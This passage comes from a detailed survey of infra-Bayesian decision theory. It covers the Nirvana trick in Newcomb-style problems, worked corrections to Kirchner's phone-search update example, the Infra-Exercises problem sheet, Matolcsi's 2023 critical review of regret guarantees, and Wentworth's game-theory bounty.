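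Which mistake Omega makes matters more than how often it makes it. Larsen illustrates the repair with an agent that follows two/one while Omega has predicted one/one and mistakenly leaves box B empty. The agent takes both boxes, the predicted policy takes one, and the mismatch leads to Nirvana. This changes a harmless entry of 100 in the four-by-four table to infinity. To remove the harmful 1, Omega must sometimes fill box B for an agent it expects to take both boxes. If its only mistake were leaving the box empty, two/one and two/two would still tie at 1.

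Kosoy and Appel's post includes both the biased-coin version that Kosoy later described to Filan and a repair that keeps the predictor perfect. For every positive ε, the troublesome entry is infinite, but at ε = 0 it drops to 1. Kosoy and Appel prevent the drop by labelling each route to Nirvana as possible or impossible, separately from its probability. A route can then have probability zero and still count as possible, so Murphy avoids it. They call a measure with these labels a surmeasure. With the labels, one/one and two/one guarantee 100, two/two guarantees 1 and one/two guarantees 0, which is what each policy would earn against a perfect Omega. Someone who dislikes surmeasures can instead use the acausal hypothesis directly, without a set of environments.

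### How large Nirvana has to be

Diffractor and Vanessa described two versions of the trick in 2020. Nirvana can be an infinite reward or the highest ordinary reward at every step from then on. They consider the second version more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. Larsen uses only infinite reward and does not discuss what a finite reward would change.

His own example shows the difference. Suppose the agent plays noisy transparent Newcomb once, with ε = 0.01, and a mismatch earns $101, the most the game can pay. If the agent follows two/one and Omega has predicted two/two, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2. Following two/two in that environment also gives an expected reward of 2, so the two policies tie again. Any larger reward for a mismatch breaks the tie in favour of two/one. But Murphy switches to the matching environment only once Nirvana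 is worth about $9,800, and until then the agent's estimate of its expected reward under two/one is far too low.

A reader asked about Parfit's hitchhiker, and the reply used similar arithmetic. Suppose the driver is right 99 percent of the time, and surviving is worth 0.4 to someone who pays, 0.5 to someone who doesn't, and dying is worth 0. If Nirvana is worth 100, paying guarantees 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing guarantees 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If Nirvana is worth only 1, Murphy can lower the payoff by letting the driver mispredict a payer, so paying guarantees only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The agent still pays, but by a narrow margin that has little to do with the benefit of being rescued. The person who replied warned that small changes to such a problem could make the agent choose wrongly.

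### Evidential decision theory in disguise?

One reader suspected that the distillation had only restated evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about one's reward. An evidential agent that is certain Omega never errs also compares 100 with 1 in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxes. Larsen agreed that the two coincide there, but replied that they differ in counterfactual mugging. An evidential agent updates on the coin toss and refuses to pay. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because of its off-history values, as does an updateless agent, which follows the policy that was best before the toss.

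This is a good answer, but a reader of the distillation alone could not have checked it, because the text covers neither counterfactual mugging nor off-history values. The text does include a case where evidential and infra-Bayesian agents act differently, noisy transparent Newcomb. An evidential agent that sees $100 in box B takes both boxes, since $101 is more than $100. It also takes both when B is empty, so with ε = 0.01 its expected reward is 2. The infra-Bayesian agent takes both boxes only when B is empty, and its expected reward is 99.01.

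The agent also takes only box B when it sees that the box is full. Suppose it would take both boxes if B were empty. In the environment where Omega has predicted two/one (two boxes if B is empty, one if it is full), a full box has probability 0.99 and the empty-box branch contributes 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 = 99.01. In the environment where Omega has predicted two/two, a full box has probability 0.01 and the empty-box branch contributes 0.99, so taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × 101 + 0.99 = 2. Acting against the prediction has infinite value in either environment, so the agent compares 99.01 with 2 and takes one box, forgoing the extra dollar.

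### Does the trick explain anything?

In another thread, a critic called the Nirvana trick an artificial intervention. The critic argued that if the infinite entries are there only so that Murphy will ignore them, we might as well cross them out by hand, and then the theory returns only what we put in. The critic thought the failure in transparent Newcomb showed this clearly.

The critic is right that crossing out the infinite entries gives the same guarantees in both of Larsen's perfect-prediction tables. But crossing out every case in which Omega was wrong would also remove the harmful 1 from the four-by-four table and give the right answer. The trick removes only the mistakes that the agent has a chance of exposing. That restriction is a substantive claim about which predictions can matter to an agent, and the dispute is about whether it is a good one.

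The reply to the critic said that a newer formulation no longer needs Nirvana, since it can assign no probability to anything that follows a mismatch. Its main argument was about learning. Most discussions of Newcomb's problem assume that the agent already knows how Omega works, whereas a learning agent has to find out. An ordinary reinforcement learner does well in repeated Newcomb, presumably because it discovers that one-boxing pays 100 and two-boxing pays 1, but it can fail to reach the best reward in other repeated games with predictors. The reply said that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward as long as the game is pseudocausal, but that this result describes what a learner should achieve and does not supply a practical algorithm. The 2026 software implementation includes a test on Newcomb's problem. The distillation has no example of learning. Another reader asked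 why a Bayesian shouldn't adopt updateless decision theory instead.

Larsen presents pseudocausality as a fairness condition. Someone can always invent a problem that rewards everyone except the followers of one particular decision theory, and a theory shouldn't have to succeed on such a problem. The reply to the critic defended the condition on the grounds that a learner has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. Suppose an agent follows two/one and believes that Omega is perfect. If it finds box B empty, it has learned that this belief is false and should stop acting on it. The critic thought that learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulty.

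The defence is persuasive for an agent that has to learn about its predictor, and accepting it gives up little. With infinite Nirvana, the rule selects the right policy even if Omega wrongly fills the box only once in a million games. The rule fails only for predictors that never make this mistake, and an agent could never be certain from experience that it had met one.

The person who wrote the reply later corrected part of it. In the physicalist version of the theory, pseudocausality is not quite the right condition, and an agent playing a repeated version of transparent Newcomb would take one box. The agent can still depart from updateless decision theory in more complicated cases. Suppose the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes. A physicalist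 agent might take both boxes, because it may regard whoever pressed the other button as "not really me" and so have no prediction of what that person would do.

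## The smartphone example and the first exercises, 2022

A reader of the 2020 sequence had asked for a worked example of an update but did not get one. In March 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski posted *[Closed] Job Offering*, an advertisement for someone to help explain the theory. Several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the existing posts, and he suspected that nearly everyone did. He had worked through the first three posts carefully and gone back to his notes more than once, but still could not use the ideas confidently in his own research.

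Demski wanted the effort because infra-Bayesianism, unlike logical induction and ordinary Bayesian theory, offers a systematic way to limit what an agent loses through bad decisions. The work would include new explanations from the ground up and help with a textbook and an exercise sheet. Applicants had to be able to understand all the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis and convex analysis. Someone later asked whether the offer had led to a hire and to any results, and was told that it had.

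### A definition in the comments

One commenter had read four posts of the sequence and still did not know what an inframeasure was "in words". Someone replied that an infradistribution is mostly a generalisation of a set of probability distributions, with a good update rule that such sets lack. The agent's prior must include an imprecise hypothesis that contains the true world, and it must have few enough other hypotheses to keep the limit on the agent's losses tight.

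This short explanation includes the prior over sets, but its writer could not remember why the agent shouldn't simply update every distribution in the set. One of the theory's authors explained that doing so would make the agent's later choices conflict with its plan.

The same author doubted that the guarantees depend on the update rule, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance never has to update, so its regret is well defined without an update rule. The author had recently found limits on regret for one class of repeated choices. Over n rounds, total regret grows roughly as the square root of n, or as the logarithm of n if the best option has a clear lead. These results used a class of hypotheses even narrower than credal sets, and it was still unclear how much of the general theory an agent needs.

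Another reader asked whether a beta distribution is an infradistribution, since changing its parameters gives different distributions. A single beta distribution over a coin's bias is an ordinary Bayesian belief, because it assigns a definite probability to every range of biases. A family of beta distributions is closer to a credal set, but to make it one, the agent must leave the members unweighted and add all their mixtures, most of which are not beta distributions.

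### Two beliefs about a phone

Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) came closer to giving readers the worked update they had wanted. Kirchner promises pretty pictures and high school mathematics. In the example, someone looking for a phone in a dark room has a rough idea of where it is, which Kirchner draws as a bell curve. A red light blinks further to the right, and Bayes' rule moves the curve towards it. If the prior has a hump at each end of the room, the blink raises the right hump and lowers the left one.

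In the infra-Bayesian version, the two humps become two separate priors, and the searcher assigns no probability to either being right. The update scales each curve by how well it predicted the light, so, as Kirchner points out, the searcher can still see which belief did better. This illustrates well why the theory needs measures whose totals differ from 1.

A blink makes some positions less likely without ruling them out, so the update multiplies the measure at each position x by a likelihood L(x), the probability of seeing this light if the phone is at x. The remaining share, 1 − L(x), belongs to the branch where the searcher does not see this light. A function g gives the reward on that branch, and the off-history value is the expected value of (1 − L) × g.

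Kirchner instead introduces g as how much the searcher cares about what the observation has made unlikely. He sets it to 0 for a searcher with nothing to fear and to 1 for one who dares not be wrong because someone else is asleep in the room. He reports that with g = 1, the belief that predicted the light badly "is taking off". He concludes that a cautious searcher follows the light but never gives up the other belief, and at the slightest sign of trouble throws away everything learned and starts again. He compares this to preparing for rare disasters, and worries that noise could ruin the updates.

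### Testing the two settings of g

The calculation is simple enough to do by hand if the room has only two places, left and right. The numbers here are invented. If the phone is on the right, the searcher always sees a light there. If it is on the left, a reflection produces the same light one time in five. Under the right-hand belief, the phone has a 75 percent chance of being on the right, and under the left-hand belief, it is certain to be on the left. The probability of seeing the light is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 under the first belief and 0.2 under the second.

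With g = 0, there are no off-history values, and the rule divides both measures by the smaller probability, 0.2. With g = 1, the off-history values are the probabilities of seeing no light, 0.2 and 0.8. The rule subtracts 0.2 from each and divides everything by 0.8.

| | Right-hand belief | Left-hand belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the light | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total and offset with g = 0 | 4 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
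| Total and offset with g = 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

Setting g = 1 gives the poor predictor's belief an offset, which raises its value and makes it less likely to be the worst case. It does not increase the relative size of that belief's measure, because the right-hand belief's total is four times the other's in both cases. Suppose finding the phone is worth 1 and the searcher can look in only one place.

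| | Right-hand belief | Left-hand belief | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0, look right | 3.75 | 0 | 0 |
| g = 0, look left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| g = 1, look right | 0.9375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| g = 1, look left | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |

When the searcher sees a light on the right, it looks on the left if g = 0 and on the right if g = 1. This reverses Kirchner's moral, because the poor predictor determines where the searcher looks in the setting he calls carefree.

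The reason is what the searcher plans to do if there is no light. In this room, seeing no light proves that the phone is on the left. A searcher who would then look left is sure to find it, so the reward on that branch is 1, while one who would look right is sure to miss it, so the reward is 0. The two settings of g describe these two plans, not degrees of caution.

A searcher who plans to look right if there is a light and left if there isn't succeeds with probability 0.95 under the right-hand belief and 0.8 under the left-hand one. Looking left in both cases guarantees only 0.25. With g = 1, looking right after the light appears is therefore still the better choice, as planned. But if the searcher is committed to looking right when there is no light, also looking right after a light means never finding the phone under the left-hand belief. Looking left after a light is then better, because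 it guarantees 0.05. With a constant g between 0 and 1, looking right after a light is better whenever g exceeds 1/12.

Kirchner also ties the worry about outliers to the wrong setting of g. Suppose the left-hand belief had given the observation probability 0.01. With g = 0, the totals become 80 and 1, and one surprising observation makes the belief that predicted it worst even more likely to decide the choice. With g = 1, the totals become 1 and 0.0125, and the left-hand belief has an offset of 0.9875. Its value can't fall below that offset, so it hardly ever affects the choice.

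The searcher also does not start again at the slightest contrary sign. If a second observation has a probability of 0.2 under the right-hand belief and 0.8 under the left-hand one, updating again with g = 1 brings both totals back to 1 and both offsets back to 0, because the second observation is as strong as the first and cancels it. After three observations like the first and one like the second, the right-hand total would be 16 times the left-hand one, matching the Bayesian odds of 16 to 1.

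The rule with g = 1 appeared earlier in economics and statistics. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* compares the rule that updates every prior with the Dempster–Shafer rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had derived from axioms about preferences. For bets on single events, setting g to 1 gives the Dempster–Shafer formula. Where beliefs fit both Dempster–Shafer theory and the multiple-prior theory, the rule amounts to keeping only the priors that gave the observation its highest probability, so it can hardly be said to cling to discredited beliefs.

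### Why the curve rises

The curve may rise because of how Kirchner draws it. He adds a term ϰ to the height of each updated curve, so the height combines the measure with the offset. If he had spread the left-hand belief's offset of 0.75 evenly over the room, the area under its curve would be 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The curve would then rise to the level of the right-hand one, but not above it.

Kirchner's footnote defines ϰ differently: its integral over the measure m equals b. If ϰ is constant, then 0.25 × ϰ = 0.75, so ϰ is 3. If the observation had a probability of 0.01 under the left-hand belief, ϰ would be 79. Adding these numbers to the curve would make the worst predictor shoot up, and the effect would grow with the surprise, as he describes. Whatever the plotting code did, the offset is value the searcher has wherever they look next, not a probability that the phone is on the left.

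Kirchner says in another footnote that the divisors for g = 0 and g = 1 are equal in his example. The first is the smallest probability that either prior gives the observation and the second is the largest, so they would be equal only if both priors gave it the same probability. In the two-place room they are 0.2 and 0.8. Kirchner is right that a shared divisor cannot change a choice based on one set, but the divisor matters once the agent has a prior over several sets. Suppose a rival hypothesis is a single distribution that gave the light a probability of 0.5, and the two hypotheses start with equal weight. Seeing the light lowers the weight of the set of phone beliefs from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, if g = 0, but raises it to 0.8/1.3, about 0.62, if g = 1.

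Kirchner leaves this prior out. He presents the theory as a way of thinking for people who can't or don't want to put a prior on their hypotheses, though he says in a footnote that he isn't convinced this situation ever arises, since one could always pick an uninformative prior. In the full theory, his two curves belong to one hypothesis, and the agent has a prior over hypotheses. If each curve were a separate hypothesis with equal prior weight, the update would follow Bayes' rule whatever g was. The weights would become 0.8 and 0.2, and looking right would be worth 0.75, compared with 0.25 for looking left.

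A reader told Kirchner that the post never made clear how g related to the distributions or the update rules. He agreed, and said he had kept the post too informal because a rigorous derivation would have needed so much measure theory. He did not discuss the rising curve in his answer.

### Why no constant is enough

In the coin example from 2020, setting g to 0, 1 or any other constant can't break the tie between saying "heads" and saying "tails". COPY and REVERSE HEADS both give heads a probability of one half, so a constant g adds the same off-history value to both, and the rule then subtracts it. Both answers still have a worst case of 0. To break the tie, the agent has to use the rewards its plan would have earned on tails, which are 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. A constant worked for the phone only because each plan for the dark was certain either to succeed or to fail.

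The economists Hanany and Klibanoff found the same dependence on plans in a different kind of update rule. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, they keep a decision-maker consistent by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, which they select based on the observation, the options that were available and the plan the decision-maker chose.

In the coin example, a rule of this kind could keep only the mixtures that give COPY a weight of at most one half. After heads, saying "tails" then guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees 0, which matches the plan of always saying "tails". If the agent had been committed to saying "heads" when the coin showed tails, the rule would have to keep the mixtures that give COPY a weight of at least one half. So the agent has to remember its plan under this kind of rule as well as with a-measures, but a-measures let it do so without discarding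 any member of its set.

### Learning by proof

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), released on 1 September 2022, is a problem sheet for people who wanted to prove things with the theory themselves. Appel wrote the original sheet, and Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Larsen added definitions, commentary and proof sketches in a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Parker and Garrod did this work as part of SERI's summer research fellowship, with Appel as their mentor. Together they spent about 400 hours learning the theory, mainly by solving and then polishing the original problems, and afterwards made an introductory video series.

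The sheet leads up to the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures, which *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* informally describes as two ways of viewing the same object. This is the correspondence between sets and functions that adamShimi had illustrated without giving the harder half of the proof. The exercises break the proof into steps, and a reader can first work through most of them on an ordinary graph.

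One early problem concerns a function f defined for every real number, positive or negative. It has four properties:

- f is concave.
- f never decreases.
- f(0) is at least 0.
- f is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two of its values never differ by more than their inputs do.

The task is to show that every straight line lying on or above f has the form mx + b, with b at least 0 and m between 0 and 1.

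The condition on b is immediate. The line's height at 0 is b, and it cannot be below f(0), which is at least 0.

For the lower limit on m, suppose the line slopes downwards. Far enough to the right, it falls below f(0). Since f never decreases, f is at least f(0) there, so the line is below f.

For the upper limit, suppose m is greater than 1. At a distance d to the left of 0, the line's height is b − md. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, f(−d) is at least f(0) − d. When d is greater than (b − f(0))/(m − 1), the line's height is less than f(0) − d, so the line is again below f. This proves all three conditions.

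An earlier problem shows that a continuous concave function is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the lines above it. Together, the two results imply that f(x) is the lowest value of mx + b over a collection of allowed lines. When there is only one possible outcome, each of these lines is an a-measure, so f is a worst case over a set of a-measures. Later problems replace the number x with a reward function and the slope m with a measure. A reader who posted solutions ended by noting the worst-case selection and calling it neat.

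The prose introductions assume from the start that the agent faces Murphy, an imaginary adversary who brings about the worst case. The exercises instead derive the focus on the worst case from properties of the agent's valuations. The most important property is concavity, which lets an agent gain by hedging. An agent that considers the best case has a convex function, so hedging never helps it. This derivation partly answers Rohin Shah's doubt about whether anything forces the agent to consider the worst case. It still depends on accepting concavity as reasonable, but that is easier to discuss than an imaginary adversary.

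The argument against downward slopes depends on increasing x, so it works only because x is not confined to the range from 0 to 1. Lifting the same restriction on rewards let Kosoy and Appel drop signed measures.

The 1-Lipschitz condition limits the total of each measure to 1, as Larsen had said in his reply about a-measures, but a reader could easily miss this restriction. The phone beliefs updated with g = 1 satisfy it, with totals of 1 and 0.25, but those updated with g = 0 have totals of 4 and 1. The same proof works with a larger fixed limit, so the restriction simplifies the first sheet without changing the idea.

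Writing out a proof also exposes mistakes that readers can miss when they feel they understand the material. In the first solution, the reader splits an affine function f into a linear part and a constant. The reader correctly defines the linear part as f(x) − f(0), but then claims that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for the original function. If f(x) = x + 1, then f(1 + 1) is 3, while f(1) + f(1) is 4. The claim is true only after subtracting the constant, which is the part that becomes b in an a-measure. Another commenter on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* wanted the sheet to direct beginners to a guide on writing proofs, since they might otherwise get stuck or wrongly believe they had proved something.

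The exercises therefore suit someone who already wants to learn the mathematics. Parker and Garrod recommended starting with their videos, because without them the problems could seem like abstract mathematics unconnected to alignment. Appel conceded that the first sheet was some distance from much of the later work. None of the seven problems in the reader's solutions involves an observation, so people who wanted to practise updates had to wait for sources such as *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, which has calculation exercises at nearly high school level.

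## Scholars' explanations, rewrites and criticism in 2023

David Matolcsi, who came from pure mathematics, spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as his mentor in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. On 28 February 2023 he published a mostly critical review of the theory for people considering whether to study it themselves. A technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023), contains the mathematics behind his main doubt, which concerned what anyone could prove at the time about agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world.

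### A policy that learns everything and still fails

He begins with classical learning theory. Each turn, an agent plays X, which has a loss of 0, or Y, which has a loss of 1. It then observes a 0 or a 1. Its action does not affect the observation, so it should always play X. Its hypotheses are all "bandits", worlds in which the chance of each observation depends only on the action just taken.

A strange policy plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X the first time they don't. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that the pattern is still going halves every turn, so the policy wastes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 turns on average, which is negligible over many turns. (Matolcsi calls this equal-odds bandit the worst one for the policy. A bandit that produces 0 about 73 percent of the time is slightly worse, at about 2.15 wasted turns, but his conclusion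 still holds.) The policy therefore has almost no regret under any of its hypotheses. But if the real observations keep alternating forever, it never switches to X.

A larger class of hypotheses can include the alternating sequence, but then another sequence causes the same problem. Matolcsi uses a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. It starts 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. No finite-state machine can keep producing it indefinitely, so an agent whose hypotheses are all such machines may have a policy that fails on exactly this sequence.

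He concedes that the example is contrived, since nothing explains why an agent would have this particular flaw. But the sequence follows a simple rule and could occur in the world, and low regret on the agent's own hypotheses does not protect against it.

### When a law rules out the failure

In the infra-Bayesian version, each hypothesis is a law that limits what Murphy can do. Matolcsi gives Murphy a goal by adding a loss of 10 whenever the observation is 1.

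He first gives each action a fixed range for the chance of a 1. The strange policy still has low regret, whether or not a law lets Murphy make a 1 almost certain. If it does, Murphy prefers showing 1 every turn, which makes the agent lose about 10, to showing an alternating sequence, which makes it lose 5 on average plus 1 for playing Y. If the law keeps the chance of a 1 below 99 percent, the alternating pattern soon breaks by accident.

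The result is better for the square-free sequence. Suppose that one of the agent's laws fixes every fourth and every ninth observation at 0 and lets Murphy choose the rest, and that the policy plays Y throughout the square-free sequence.

| What Murphy does | Share of 1s | Average loss per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Shows 1 wherever the law allows | 0.667 | 6.67 |
| Shows the square-free sequence, and the agent plays Y | 0.608 | 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 |

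Murphy now gains by setting the trap. Under this law, the policy loses 7.08 per turn, whereas always playing X would have lost 6.67, so an agent with low regret under this law can't have that flaw.

A less detailed law would not have been enough. If it fixed only every fourth observation, Murphy could show 1 in three quarters of the turns and cause the agent a loss of 7.5, more than the trap would. So a law protects the agent from a mistake only if the mistake causes a greater loss than the harm that the law allows but that doesn't actually happen. Matolcsi concludes that the agent needs a very broad class of detailed laws, though he doesn't know how broad. He still counts this as an improvement, because an agent can have such laws without an exact model of the sequence.

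His proof that an agent can learn any class of such bandit laws is simple. The agent mostly plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often. Murphy can make a bad action look good only by being generous whenever the agent plays it. Once Murphy stops, the average rises and the agent switches to the action with the best guarantee. (The proof says that action's average loss ends up at most c − ε, where c is its worst-case loss, but it should say c + ε.)

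### What an ideal Bayesian can already do

Kosoy and Appel's original example of a partial hypothesis was that every other bit in a sequence is 0. Matolcsi points to a result that weakens this as an argument for their theory. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that a normalized form of Solomonoff induction, which puts a prior on all computable sequences and favours short programs, learns to predict the zeros even if no program can compute the other bits. They left open whether it also learns the right probability when those bits are 0 only 80 percent of the time, but Matolcsi guesses that it does.

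Kosoy and Appel's example shows a limit on agents with restricted hypotheses, not on Bayesian prediction in general. Partial hypotheses still have a use, since Solomonoff induction is uncomputable.

Acting is harder than predicting, as another of Matolcsi's examples illustrates. The observations spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000, a thousand good observations will follow. The good observations don't come, and a new message contains the same promise for turn 10,000, and so on. With a suitably odd prior, an agent that follows the best policy for that prior keeps playing Y. By his calculation, this can last for (ln 5)/9, or about 18 percent, of the agent's effective lifespan. An infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior over laws has the same weakness.

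### The hot stove

One of Matolcsi's objections imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent attributes everything else to Murphy, so it isn't surprised by rain or a stubbed toe. Then the sun comes out and it finds a coin in its pocket. Murphy would never have allowed so much good luck just to trick the agent into a burn, so none of the agent's laws explains what has happened. The agent can now touch the stove and still have low regret.

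Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule this out, but replied that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

She then looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour, and her example shows why this is difficult. Observation p has a loss of 0 and q has a loss of 1, while action a has a loss of 0 and b has a loss of 0.1. The agent's only law allows anything. Always playing a is optimal, but so is playing b after p and a otherwise, because Murphy will show q every time and the agent will never play b. If the law required Murphy to show p in at least a tenth of the turns, the second policy would lose an extra 0.01 per turn on average, and the agent would have a reason to avoid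 it.

The best remedy Matolcsi had heard of adds laws under which events unrelated to the stove harm the agent by at most some average amount. He doubts that anyone can state such a law properly. A law about fixed periods, such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns", is false in a world with ever-longer runs of good and bad luck, like the coin in Gelb's example. A law about the agent's whole life would have to mention how patient the agent is, and that makes learning impossible. For example, if a stove might turn things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent can find out only by being burned for that long.

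Kosoy's tentative answer was that the agent may have to touch the stove occasionally. With a rich enough prior, there is always some way that touching it could help, so "the stove always burns my hand" is never completely settled. Matolcsi accepted that every agent has to explore, but found it odd that a change in the weather could undo a lesson the agent had learned.

### The review's verdicts

The review compares infra-Bayesianism with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Matolcsi goes through AIXI's known weaknesses and judges how much infra-Bayesianism helps with each.

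| Weakness of AIXI | Matolcsi's verdict on infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|
| The prior is uncomputable and learning is extremely slow | It does not try to solve this yet |
| Some mistakes are irreversible | This needs a separate theory |
| The true world is missing from the hypotheses | It improves matters, but he cannot tell by how much |
| Other agents are as complex as the agent itself | It has only very preliminary results |
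| Predictors respond to the agent's policy | It handles these problems well |

The posts open with large problems and continue with pages of formulas, so he had expected the formulas to solve most of those problems. He found many definitions and conjectures, but very few theorems showing that infra-Bayesian agents have a desirable property AIXI lacks. He doesn't blame Kosoy, since the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. But he tells newcomers to try building their own framework before they spend months on hers, because so far the case for infra-Bayesianism rests mainly on her judgement that it is the right direction.

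Matolcsi also doubts that a theory of ideal agents will help with real ones. The argument for such a theory is that a strong chess player approximates perfect play, so we can predict some moves by studying perfect play instead of the player's brain. Matolcsi replies that Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but a better theory of rational choice would not have helped British generals predict him or his schoolteacher make him peaceful. He expects the first dangerous AI systems to be just as far from any ideal. Kosoy guessed that a sufficiently capable agent would be at least approximately infra-Bayesian, and that understanding the ideal would tell us something useful about the approximations. No theorem in the sequence could settle this disagreement, because it depends on what future systems will be like.

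Matolcsi finds the physicalist branch more interesting, partly because it offers an answer to a problem it wasn't designed for. Suppose an AI cares about people and then learns from a chemistry book that everything is made of atoms. If its values refer to objects in its old model of the world, it may no longer be able to determine what to value. A physicalist agent values computations, and a computation that it has found running is still running after the agent refines its model of physics. The drawback is that timing doesn't matter to the agent, so it would accept simulating someone's life one moment at a time, a thousand years apart, or even running the moments out of order.

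He still considers this branch a failure because of the monotonicity principle, under which no computation can have negative value. The best answer he had heard from Kosoy was that in a finite universe, any region filled with suffering can't be used for happiness, but he didn't want to rely on that. Kosoy thought it was better to work out the mathematics than to argue at length about questions nobody understands well yet.

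The review ends by advising anyone still interested to wait for a more readable version of the sequence, which Kosoy had told the reviewer might be only months away. The series that includes *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* did not appear until 2025.

### A bounty for an explanation in game theory

In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prize for a different kind of introduction. *$500 Bounty/Contest* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with his best guess about the theory, which is that the agent is a Bayesian who believes the environment contains an adversary. That would make the problem a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He suspected that Kosoy and Appel had rederived a good deal of game theory in needlessly abstract language without mentioning it.

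Wentworth asked for a translation of the main definitions and results, with as little measure theory as possible. An explanation of where the comparison fails could also win. Entrants had until the end of April and had to improve on his own three-paragraph sample. The sample neatly explains why the set of environments must be convex. An adversary who can choose between two environments can also toss a coin to choose, so the set must contain their mixtures.

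Readers added $980 to the prize. One of them soon reported hearing that the theory might not be very insightful, and now expected it to amount to ordinary game theory. Another recalled Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic view basically works.

It does work if the game has the right rules. The bet from the first section was worth 0.54 to an agent with a prior over two hypotheses. It has the same value in a game where a chance move selects a hypothesis using the prior weights, Murphy sees the result but the agent doesn't, and Murphy then picks the worst member of that hypothesis. If Murphy could also choose the hypothesis, the bet would be worth 0. If Murphy had to move without seeing the result of the chance move, the game would be the one in Rohin Shah's summary, where the ticket on matching bits was worth 0.5 instead of 0.1. Wentworth's sample leaves out the chance move, so it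 describes only what happens within a single hypothesis.

The game also makes the problem with updating easier to see. In the 2020 coin example, Murphy chooses between COPY and REVERSE HEADS before the toss. An agent that updates each environment separately treats heads as the start of a new game, in which Murphy can choose again without considering what happens on tails. When the agent keeps track of the off-history values, Murphy makes only one choice for the whole game.

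The one real difference from a textbook game is that the agents described in 2020 can't randomize in secret. Normally both players can, and then it doesn't matter who commits first, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Because these agents can't, it matters a great deal that Murphy moves second.

### Murphy under the law

*A Very Non-Technical Explanation of the Basics of Infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023), published on 26 April, retells Matolcsi's companion post without formulas. In it, Murphy is a malevolent deity who can read the agent's mind but has to obey a law, and the agent spends its life finding out what the law is.

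This time the agent guesses the digits of the square-free sequence, in which every fourth digit is 0. A policy with low regret under the law "every fourth digit is 0" must do about as well against Murphy as that law allows. Murphy knows each guess in advance and can make every guess wrong except those for the fixed digits, so the most a policy can guarantee is getting a quarter of the digits right. A low-regret policy must therefore get at least about a quarter right on the square-free sequence, because otherwise Murphy would choose that sequence and the policy would have high regret.

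The guarantee covers only the total. Matolcsi notes that the agent might guess 1 every time and so be wrong on every fourth digit but right on many others. It would be right about 61 percent of the time overall, far above the required 25 percent. But the requirement is that low only because the agent has no private coin. With one, it could guess 0 on every fourth digit and toss the coin for the rest, which would guarantee 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 percent, slightly more than it would get by always guessing 1.

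Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth digits themselves. Kosoy replied that we shouldn't expect this, because a wrong guess might make other digits easier to predict. She cares about how well the agent achieves its goals overall.

In the story, the agent makes some random guesses, gets a few right, and rules out the hypothesis that Murphy has no restrictions. This follows from the update rule, which removes all the hypothesis's weight even though the evidence doesn't contradict it. An unrestricted Murphy could have let the agent guess right, but it could also have made every guess wrong. In the worst case, then, the agent never makes a right guess, and nothing it would do after one can change the guarantee. The gap is therefore 0. The same thing happens to the agent with the stove. Good luck removes the weight of every law that left Murphy free to prevent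 it, and if no other law is left, the rule doesn't specify what to do.

Matolcsi explains better than any earlier introduction what the theorems about learning guarantee, which is one of the five points that distinguish infra-Bayesianism from older work. He also makes clear that the agent has many hypotheses and takes the worst case within each. He gives the hypotheses no prior weights and instead asks for low regret under each one. This loses little because, as his companion post proves, for a countable class of hypotheses with positive weights, the average regret tends to zero exactly when the regret under each hypothesis does. He leaves out the update rule and the offsets.

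For Newcomb's problem, he uses a law under which all the agent's losses disappear forever if it takes one box and Murphy has left that box empty. The agent occasionally tries one-boxing. In an ordinary world it finds no benefit and almost stops, but against Omega it learns that one-boxing works better.

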